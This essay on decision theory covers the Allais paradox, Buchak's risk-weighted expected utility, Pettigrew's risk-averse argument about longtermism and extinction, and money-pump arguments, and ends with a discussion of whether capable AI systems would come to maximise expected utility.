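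Broome answered by restricting redescription, so that two outcomes count as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind having refused a guaranteed fortune, then 0 and 0* are different outcomes and the person who picks A and D has broken no axiom. Otherwise they are the same outcome and the person is irrational, so Allais's example does not refute the axiom in either case.

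Under Broome's rule, the axiom alone can no longer show that anyone is irrational. We first have to settle what it is rational to care about, but many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that a single preference can't be irrational, only inconsistent with others. Broome argued that this view is untenable because, without some further restriction, even transitivity would no longer constrain preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the argument has some force but doesn't defeat a moderate version of Hume's view. Either way, to apply Broome's rule we still have to decide whether a guarantee is worth anything in itself, which is the question that divided Allais and Savage.

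Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) formalize a similar idea in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. In their framework, an outcome includes which option you chose and what would have happened under every option. A doctor can then count killing a patient with a new drug as worse than failing to save one with the old drug, although both patients die. They prove that preferences over these outcomes can satisfy all the usual axioms, including independence.

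They apply this to the common ratio choices between 3,000 and 4,000. If outcomes are described only as amounts of money, the second pair of lotteries is the first pair diluted with a 75% chance of nothing, so the axiom requires the same choice in both pairs. If outcomes are described more fully, getting nothing after choosing one lottery is a different outcome from getting nothing after choosing the other. The two lotteries in the second pair are then diluted with different outcomes, so the axiom doesn't apply.

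However, this kind of consistency is easy to achieve. To reproduce the popular choices, Koch and colleagues add a term 1 − e^(−λr) to the money received, where r is the amount by which your lottery beat the other one. They report that a λ of 0.003 or more works. At 0.003, getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $160,000. Even with the smallest λ that works, it is as bad as losing more than $10,000. A formula that penalizes such outcomes less might do better, but this one describes a consistent person whom few of us would call sensible. Koch and colleagues also show that adding one axiom, indifference to what the other options would have paid, restores ordinary expected utility. Whether a rational person must accept that axiom is Broome's question again.

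### Buchak's third attitude

Some people would choose A over B because they care more about how badly things might go than about how well, not because they expect any regret. Buchak (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, starts from ordinary decisions of this kind, such as whether to try for a career you love when failure would mean financial struggle.

Expected utility theory explains a choice by how much you value each outcome and how likely you think it is. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds a third attitude, which is how much weight you give to the worse outcomes relative to the better ones. She represents it with a risk function r, which plays the same role as the weighting function in rank-dependent utility. Quiggin used such a function to describe how people choose, but Buchak claims that a rational person may have one, because two people can want the same things and agree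 on all the probabilities while differing over how to pursue what they want.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth species as from her first. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, and diminishing value can't explain a preference for the first. Under Buchak's theory she may choose the first as long as r(½) is below 0.49.

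Pettigrew had earlier proposed a way to fold the third attitude back into utility, as Broome might want. He treats each outcome within a gamble as a separate thing and multiplies its utility by the ratio of its decision weight to its probability. The expected value of the adjusted numbers then equals Buchak's score. Buchak replies with a gamble that has utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², the adjusted values are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks lowest. Subtracting 5 from all the original utilities changes no preference, but the adjusted values become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, so the best outcome ranks highest. Since this harmless rescaling changes their order, the adjusted values can't be measuring how much someone wants each outcome.

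Pettigrew also raised a more serious objection, about accuracy. Take a bet that pays 100 on heads, another that pays 100 on tails, and a certain 50. Someone with r(p) = p² values these at 25, 25 and 50, while an expected utility maximiser values all three at 50. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 6,250 for the first person and 5,000 for the second. The risk-averse person's valuations are therefore less accurate overall in either case.

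Buchak answers that this person will take the certain 50, which is a good choice. In her theory, a valuation ranks options as means to one's ends and isn't a forecast of what they will pay. Counting all errors equally also assumes that a mistake about a good result matters as much as a mistake about a bad one, which a risk-averse person denies. Her reply is fair, but she concedes that we can then no longer see the agent as trying to estimate accurately what each option is worth. Pettigrew now agrees with her that rationality permits many attitudes to risk.

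### A risk-averse case for extinction

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, partly by preventing human extinction, is among the most urgent priorities. The usual argument is that the future could be so large and so good that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction has more expected value than anything else we could do with the money. Pettigrew keeps the longtermists' values but replaces expected utility with Buchak's theory. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column gives each future's weight under r(p) = p^1.5.

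| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through painless means. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their original values.

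An expected utility maximiser would readily give to the Happy Future Fund rather than save a hundred young children from a fatal illness. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, so its probability rises 100 times as much when extinction becomes less likely. Giving to the fund adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation, while saving the children would add about 7,000 ordinary ones.

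The risk function gives the long miserable future almost five times the weight of the long happy one, even though the miserable future is less likely. The happy future is the best case, so its weight is r(10⁻⁵), which is about 300 times smaller than its probability. The miserable future is the worst case, so its weight is 1 − r(1 − 10⁻⁷), which is 1.5 times its probability. Lowering the chance of extinction makes both futures more likely, which lowers the donor's score by the equivalent of about 9 million happy life-years. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises the score by about as much.

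An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme. With it, Sheila would value an even chance of 100 species at about 35 for certain. Pettigrew found that at this exponent the result holds whatever the present chance of extinction, and still holds if art, science and similar goods make the long happy future up to about 2.5 times as valuable. The result is less robust if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is. The Happy Future Fund then soon becomes the better choice at 1.5, and only a more risk-averse donor still prefers extinction.

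The result also depends heavily on the chance of the long miserable future. If that chance were one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would win at an exponent of 1.5. At one in a billion it would win at any plausible exponent, since the extra chance of a mediocre future alone would outweigh the extra chance of misery. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. Risk aversion also doesn't always count against preventing extinction. If nothing worse than extinction could happen, every risk function would favour preventing it. The argument depends on a possible future much worse than extinction, which Pettigrew includes by assuming that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good.

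Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to give to a Quiet End Foundation. Many readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. He says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw, and hopes people will think harder about risk.

### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about eight climbers roped together. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where a fall would badly injure the whole group, and she has no time to ask the others. She knows five would go on and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

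Buchak's own principle is stricter. She holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is near the limit. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, well above the 1.5 in Pettigrew's model. Pettigrew finds Buchak's principle too demanding, because it would forbid taking a risk for someone if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He proposes using an average of people's risk functions that gives more weight to the cautious ones.

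Pettigrew argues that even a risk-neutral donor may have to favour extinction, because most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too. This step depends on how people choose, and the evidence for it is weak. He cites experiments that include tests of the Allais paradox, but the pattern often reverses when the probabilities change. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people overweight small chances, whereas p^1.5 gives almost no weight to a chance of one in 100,000.

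Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question whether we should defer to other people's risk attitudes at all. They imagine two people, Ann and Bob, who both have Allais's preferences. Each would take a small benefit for certain over a gamble that might leave them with nothing, but would take a 1% chance of a large benefit over a 2% chance of the small one. A policy-maker has two options:

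| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, Ann | Small | Small | Small |
| Policy 1, Bob | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Policy 2, Ann | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Policy 2, Bob | Small | Small | Nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer Policy 1. Yet in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial policy-maker should find them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably don't show what is best for a person, which removes one reason to defer to those preferences. They explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without asking how the patient feels about gambles in general.

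Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, goes further and argues that we should reject risk aversion altogether when other people's welfare is at stake. Buchak (2026) has moved the other way, linking taking risks for another person to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among people in a July 2026 talk. If that connection holds, it might supply the principled reason to favour the cautious that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find missing.

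Mogensen uses a nearly identical two-person case against Pettigrew in particular. If we defer to people's risk attitudes out of respect for them, we should surely pick the policy they both prefer. But Pettigrew applies his averaged risk function to total welfare, which is the same under both policies, so his method is indifferent. Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we owe people a justification for the risk function we use, but not for the resulting choice. Consequentialism fixes our ends but not how to pursue them under uncertainty, which leaves room for such a justification. Mogensen is unconvinced, and his argument is stronger. Every risk function scores the two policies equally, so justifying the one we used doesn't explain to Ann and Bob why we passed over the policy they wanted.

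### People who may never exist

Deferring to others is even harder when our choice determines who they are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would certainly have a merely satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If you defer to whichever child you have, you will have chosen wrongly either way, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

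One could instead judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people it would create, but this implies that a parent should move from a quiet suburb to a slightly less pleasant city if growing up there would make the child bolder, simply because a bolder child would rate the same gamble more highly. Pettigrew's fallback is to avoid a risky option if every population that might exist would collectively reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold.

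Mogensen finds a related mathematical problem. Respecting people's attitudes seems to require working out how good a gamble is for each person, then combining the results. This can't be done for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. A natural fix is to work out each person's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, then apply the risk function again across the possible populations.

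This repair can make an added happy life count as a loss. In Mogensen's example, three states are equally likely, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10 and a different population in each. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores 6.67. If the third state gains one more person, whose life is worth living at a level of 1, the second and third states contain the same people, so the rule merges them. Two of those people get 10 in one state and nothing in the other, and the rule discounts their welfare for that risk, then applies the risk function a second time. The score drops to 4.56, although nobody is worse off. Mogensen knows of no rule that gives acceptable results when populations vary and also respects people's attitudes when populations are fixed.

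### Is extinction the best way to avoid misery?

Suppose a donor is personally risk-averse and accepts Pettigrew's numbers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the donor would still do better to work directly against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to give to either charity. For any cut in the chance of misery, moving that probability to the mediocre and happy futures is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. A defender of Pettigrew could answer that such threats are hard to remove and may return. But voluntary extinction would need everyone to stop having children, and the realistic routes to extinction, such as war or runaway climate change, would also make a long miserable future more likely.

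Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found an odd consequence of Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so someone with this risk function would rather end civilisation here. They could do so now, or wait for a technology with a 50% chance of letting them prevent civilisation on a second planet too. Acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though the only difference is that waiting might let them prevent a second gamble that they would also reject. Waiting scores lower because the possibility of two empty planets ranks between the best and worst outcomes, and adding it reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh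 leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the theory.

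## Can someone who chooses this way be exploited, and does that constrain AI?

Buchak's claim that a rational person may violate the independence axiom would be harder to accept if doing so cost that person money. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts in January 2008 that it does. His example is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave the agent worse off.

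### A switch and two pennies

*The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) first offers a choice between $24,000 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by 0.34, giving a 34% chance of $24,000 or a 33% chance of $27,000. This is a common ratio case, unlike Allais's own. Suppose you prefer the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the chance of $27,000 in the second, and would pay a penny to act on either preference.

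At noon Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you get nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05 he looks at a switch. If it is set to A, he pays you $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays you $27,000 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at A.

Before noon you are choosing between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. In 66% of cases the game then ends and you have spent the penny for nothing. In the other 34%, you choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, so you pay a second penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given you the same chance of the same prize and saved you one cent in the first case or two in the second.

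The fees could be much larger. Suppose value equals money and you weight chances of 33%, 34% and 33 in 34 at 0.295, 0.30 and 0.85. Before noon, B scores 7,965 and A scores 7,200, so you would pay up to $765 to switch from A to B. After noon, B scores 22,950 and A, now certain, scores 24,000, so you would pay up to $1,050 to switch back.

Some people who show the Allais pattern would keep their pennies in this game. Someone with the weighting function w(p) = p² chooses A and D in Allais's problem but takes the $27,000 gamble in both of Yudkowsky's choices, because when both options' chances are scaled down equally, squaring shrinks their weights by the same factor. This person can still be exploited with a different switch. It uses Savage's hundred tickets, Allais's prizes and the utilities from the earlier example of this weighting function, and it starts at Allais's option B. Before the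 draw, the person narrowly prefers A, so they pay to move there. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, both settings give 100 million and the fee is wasted. If it is between 1 and 11, the choice is between a certain 100 million, which scores 1, and a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, which scores about 1.65, so the person pays to move back to B.

Allais choosers who judge the options afresh after the draw have this problem in one of Allais's two choice situations, unless they are exactly indifferent at that point. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same options in both situations, so preferring either option after the draw conflicts with having chosen A or with having chosen D.

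### Is certainty worth paying for?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers replied that certainty has value in itself. One of them added a term for it to the $24,000 side of the first comparison. If utility equals dollars, that term must be more than about $2,206, the amount by which the gamble's average payoff exceeds the certain sum. In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered that utilities belong to outcomes and that a probability isn't an outcome. He also argued that "one time's certainty is another time's probability", because the roll at noon can turn a 34% chance into a guarantee.

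He is right about the equation, but a feeling of reassurance can be an outcome. Suppose you would enjoy this feeling between noon and 12:05 and it is worth $3,000 to you. Before noon, leaving the switch at A gives you a 34% chance of $27,000 in total value, or $9,180 on average, against $8,910 for B, so you leave the switch alone and lose nothing. This is Broome's redescription of outcomes again, and it makes you an expected utility maximiser with a taste for reassurance. Yudkowsky grants in *Allais Malaise* (2008) that if you care most about feeling good about your decision, any decision that feels good is the right one.

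He challenges people with this taste to replace the dollars with lives. Would you sacrifice one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back? Saving 24,000 people for certain, instead of taking a 33 in 34 chance of saving 27,000, gives up about 2,200 lives on average, and the chooser's peace of mind is a poor justification for that loss. The challenge has less force against Buchak's agent, who gives extra weight to the possibility that nobody is saved and isn't seeking peace of mind.

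Certainty can also be useful for planning. Yudkowsky observed in a comment that if you know you will receive $24,000 in five years, you can borrow $18,000 today at 6% interest and be confident of repaying it. He called this by far the strongest argument he could think of for treating the Allais choices as rational. But the benefit comes from what the borrower can do with the money in the meantime, so expected utility theory can include it in the outcome. The benefit also disappears if the prize arrives in five minutes.

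### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A reader of Yudkowsky's first post objected that someone who knows they will pay to move the switch back won't pay to move it in the first place. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts their later choices and plans around them. A naive agent picks whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether they will carry it out. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when they would choose differently if starting afresh.

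| Agent | Before noon | After noon, if the game continues | Cost | Chance of a prize, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays to move to B | Pays to move back to A | 1 or 2 cents | 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch at A | Leaves it at A | Nothing | 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Resolute | Pays to move to B | Leaves it at B | 1 cent | 33% chance of $27,000 |

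Another reader was happy to be naive and pay both pennies, comparing them to an insurance premium paid in a year without illness. The comparison fails because insurance sometimes pays out, whereas paying both pennies is no better than leaving the switch alone on any roll of the die.

Several readers pointed out, though, that the naive agent's losses are limited because the trick works only once. Someone guaranteed $24,000 won't agree to go back to a 34% chance of it. Circular preferences are more dangerous because the losses can repeat. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a person prefers being in Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so keeps spending money on taxis.

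The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a similar circle of trades in an interview with a male college student. In all three trials he had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, with small losses otherwise, yet each time he had put a higher price on the second bet. The experimenter sold him the second bet for 550 points, swapped it for the first, and bought the first back for 401. This left her 149 points ahead, and she could have started again. The student saw that he was losing points but doubted that she could persuade him his pattern was irrational. Although his choices were not Allais choices, they are evidence that people can tolerate being pumped.

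The sophisticated agent pays nothing for the switch but ends with the prospect they ranked lower. An operator can also make money from their foresight. Suppose the switch starts at B and, before noon, the operator offers to lock it there for a penny. The agent knows they would otherwise move it to A after noon, so they pay. They could have had the same prospect for nothing by leaving the switch alone throughout, so they end up a penny worse off than they could have been, whatever the dice show.

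Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that neither foresight nor resolve is an adequate defence. He finds compelling money pumps against agents who violate independence, transitivity or completeness (the requirement that an agent can rank any two options), but only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity. Some pumps that work despite foresight rely on backward induction, in which the agent reasons from the last choice to the first. This assumes that the agent would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational step. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider this assumption implausible and offer a pump that avoids it, but their pump is for agents with circular preferences. The lock also relies on backward induction, but it requires the agent to predict only one later choice.

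A resolute agent loses nothing because of the lock, since it would leave the switch at B anyway. The argument for independence therefore depends on whether it is rational, at 12:02 p.m., to turn down a guaranteed $24,000 in order to stick to a plan.

### Do past risks still count?

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility theory from assumptions about decision trees, diagrams of the choices and chance events an agent may meet. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a summary of the paper that Hammond called very good. Stated in terms of preferences, the argument for independence needs three assumptions:

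- A plan is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.
- A plan that is better at the start is still better when the time comes to carry it out.
- What you prefer at any point depends only on what can still happen.

Suppose you prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. By the first assumption, you prefer the plan of leaving the switch at B. By the second, you still prefer B after noon. By the third, your preference after noon is the same as it would be if nobody had rolled a die. You must therefore prefer a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000 to a certain $24,000, as the independence axiom requires. The same argument applies to any lotteries.

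The naive and sophisticated agents break the second assumption, since both change their ranking at noon. Someone could instead reject the first assumption and value a gamble stage by stage, starting from the end. This person wants the switch at A throughout, because they prefer A once the first die has landed, but chooses the 33% chance of $27,000 when a single roll settles everything. They never reverse a choice, but they would pay to replace the two rolls with one. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that earlier work on games and dynamic consistency kept the first assumption.

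Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the third. On his view, a risk that you ran but that didn't come true has been "consumed", but it still matters. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss, and the son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses, sensibly, because he has already had his chance. In the same way, someone who has come through a 66% risk of getting nothing can treat the remaining gamble as part of the larger one they chose, and leave the switch at B.

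People who follow Machina must accept that two agents with the same tastes and the same current options may rationally choose differently because one of them has survived a die roll. They must also say how far back the relevant risks go, because if every risk in a person's life counts, nobody could work out what that person should choose now. The mother's case gives them only limited support, because a defender of independence can say that she values fairness and that a treat awarded by a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat handed over without one.

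Obeying independence can also lead people to accept extreme gambles. *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one life for certain with an even chance of saving five, and saving five for certain with an even chance of saving 15. Many people would gamble in both cases. Someone who does can trade the certain life for the first gamble and, if it succeeds, trade the five lives for the second. Together, the trades exchange one certain life for a 25% chance of saving 15. If the person would always accept an even chance of tripling the number saved, ten gambles in a row, including the first, give a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving 98,415 people and otherwise save nobody. A person who obeys independence can refuse this combined gamble only by refusing one of the steps, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

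### Will capable AI systems maximise expected utility?

Yudkowsky thought his argument applied to anything with a goal. He wrote that an agent that tolerates preference reversals can't be steering the future in any coherent sense. In *The Basic AI Drives*, also from 2008, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to become expected utility maximisers, because other ways of choosing waste resources and a system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove that weakness. Yudkowsky made a similar case in his later writing on coherent decisions. If they are right, an AI system built to be cautious in Buchak's way might not stay that way as it became more capable.

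*Money pumping* proves part of the argument. Suppose an agent that obeys independence trades one lottery for another it prefers, before a draw that settles part of the uncertainty. After at least one result of the draw, the agent must hold something strictly better than it would have held without the trade. Independence is therefore enough to protect the agent from being led back to its starting point at a loss in every case. The prediction about AI needs the converse, that nothing else is enough, but the resolute agent in Yudkowsky's game is a counterexample.

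Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent who breaks one of its axioms will follow a strategy worse than another available one. That conclusion needs further premises about how the agent chooses over time. Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom. An agent that breaks it, because it can't rank some pairs of options, can still avoid being money-pumped if it never picks an option worse than one it has already turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that these arguments place very restrictive conditions on the agent. An AI system that keeps a record of its earlier choices need not meet them.

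A system that can rewrite itself wouldn't clearly come to satisfy independence either. Before noon, a sophisticated system with Allais preferences prefers that the switch stay at B. It could achieve this by deleting its preference for certainty, but adding a rule to carry out its plans would work as well, and is better by the system's own standards because it keeps that preference for choices where no earlier plan is at stake. Gustafsson would call the resulting system irrational, because after noon it acts against what it would prefer if it judged afresh. That may be a fair criticism of a person, but it is weak grounds for predicting a machine's behavior, since a program can follow a rule whether or not doing so is rational.

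Such a rule works best when the system can foresee its choices. If someone reveals the switch only after the first die has landed, the system has no plan to follow. It must either work out what it would have planned, which requires keeping track of the risks it has already run, or judge afresh and risk being exploited. Expected utility maximisers face neither problem. This is a practical reason to build AI systems that way, but it doesn't prove that capable systems will become expected utility maximisers. The reason is stronger the more often a system meets someone who knows its preferences and controls when it receives offers.

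Designers who only want a cautious system can avoid this problem. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money is cautious but obeys independence, so it loses nothing to Yudkowsky's switch.
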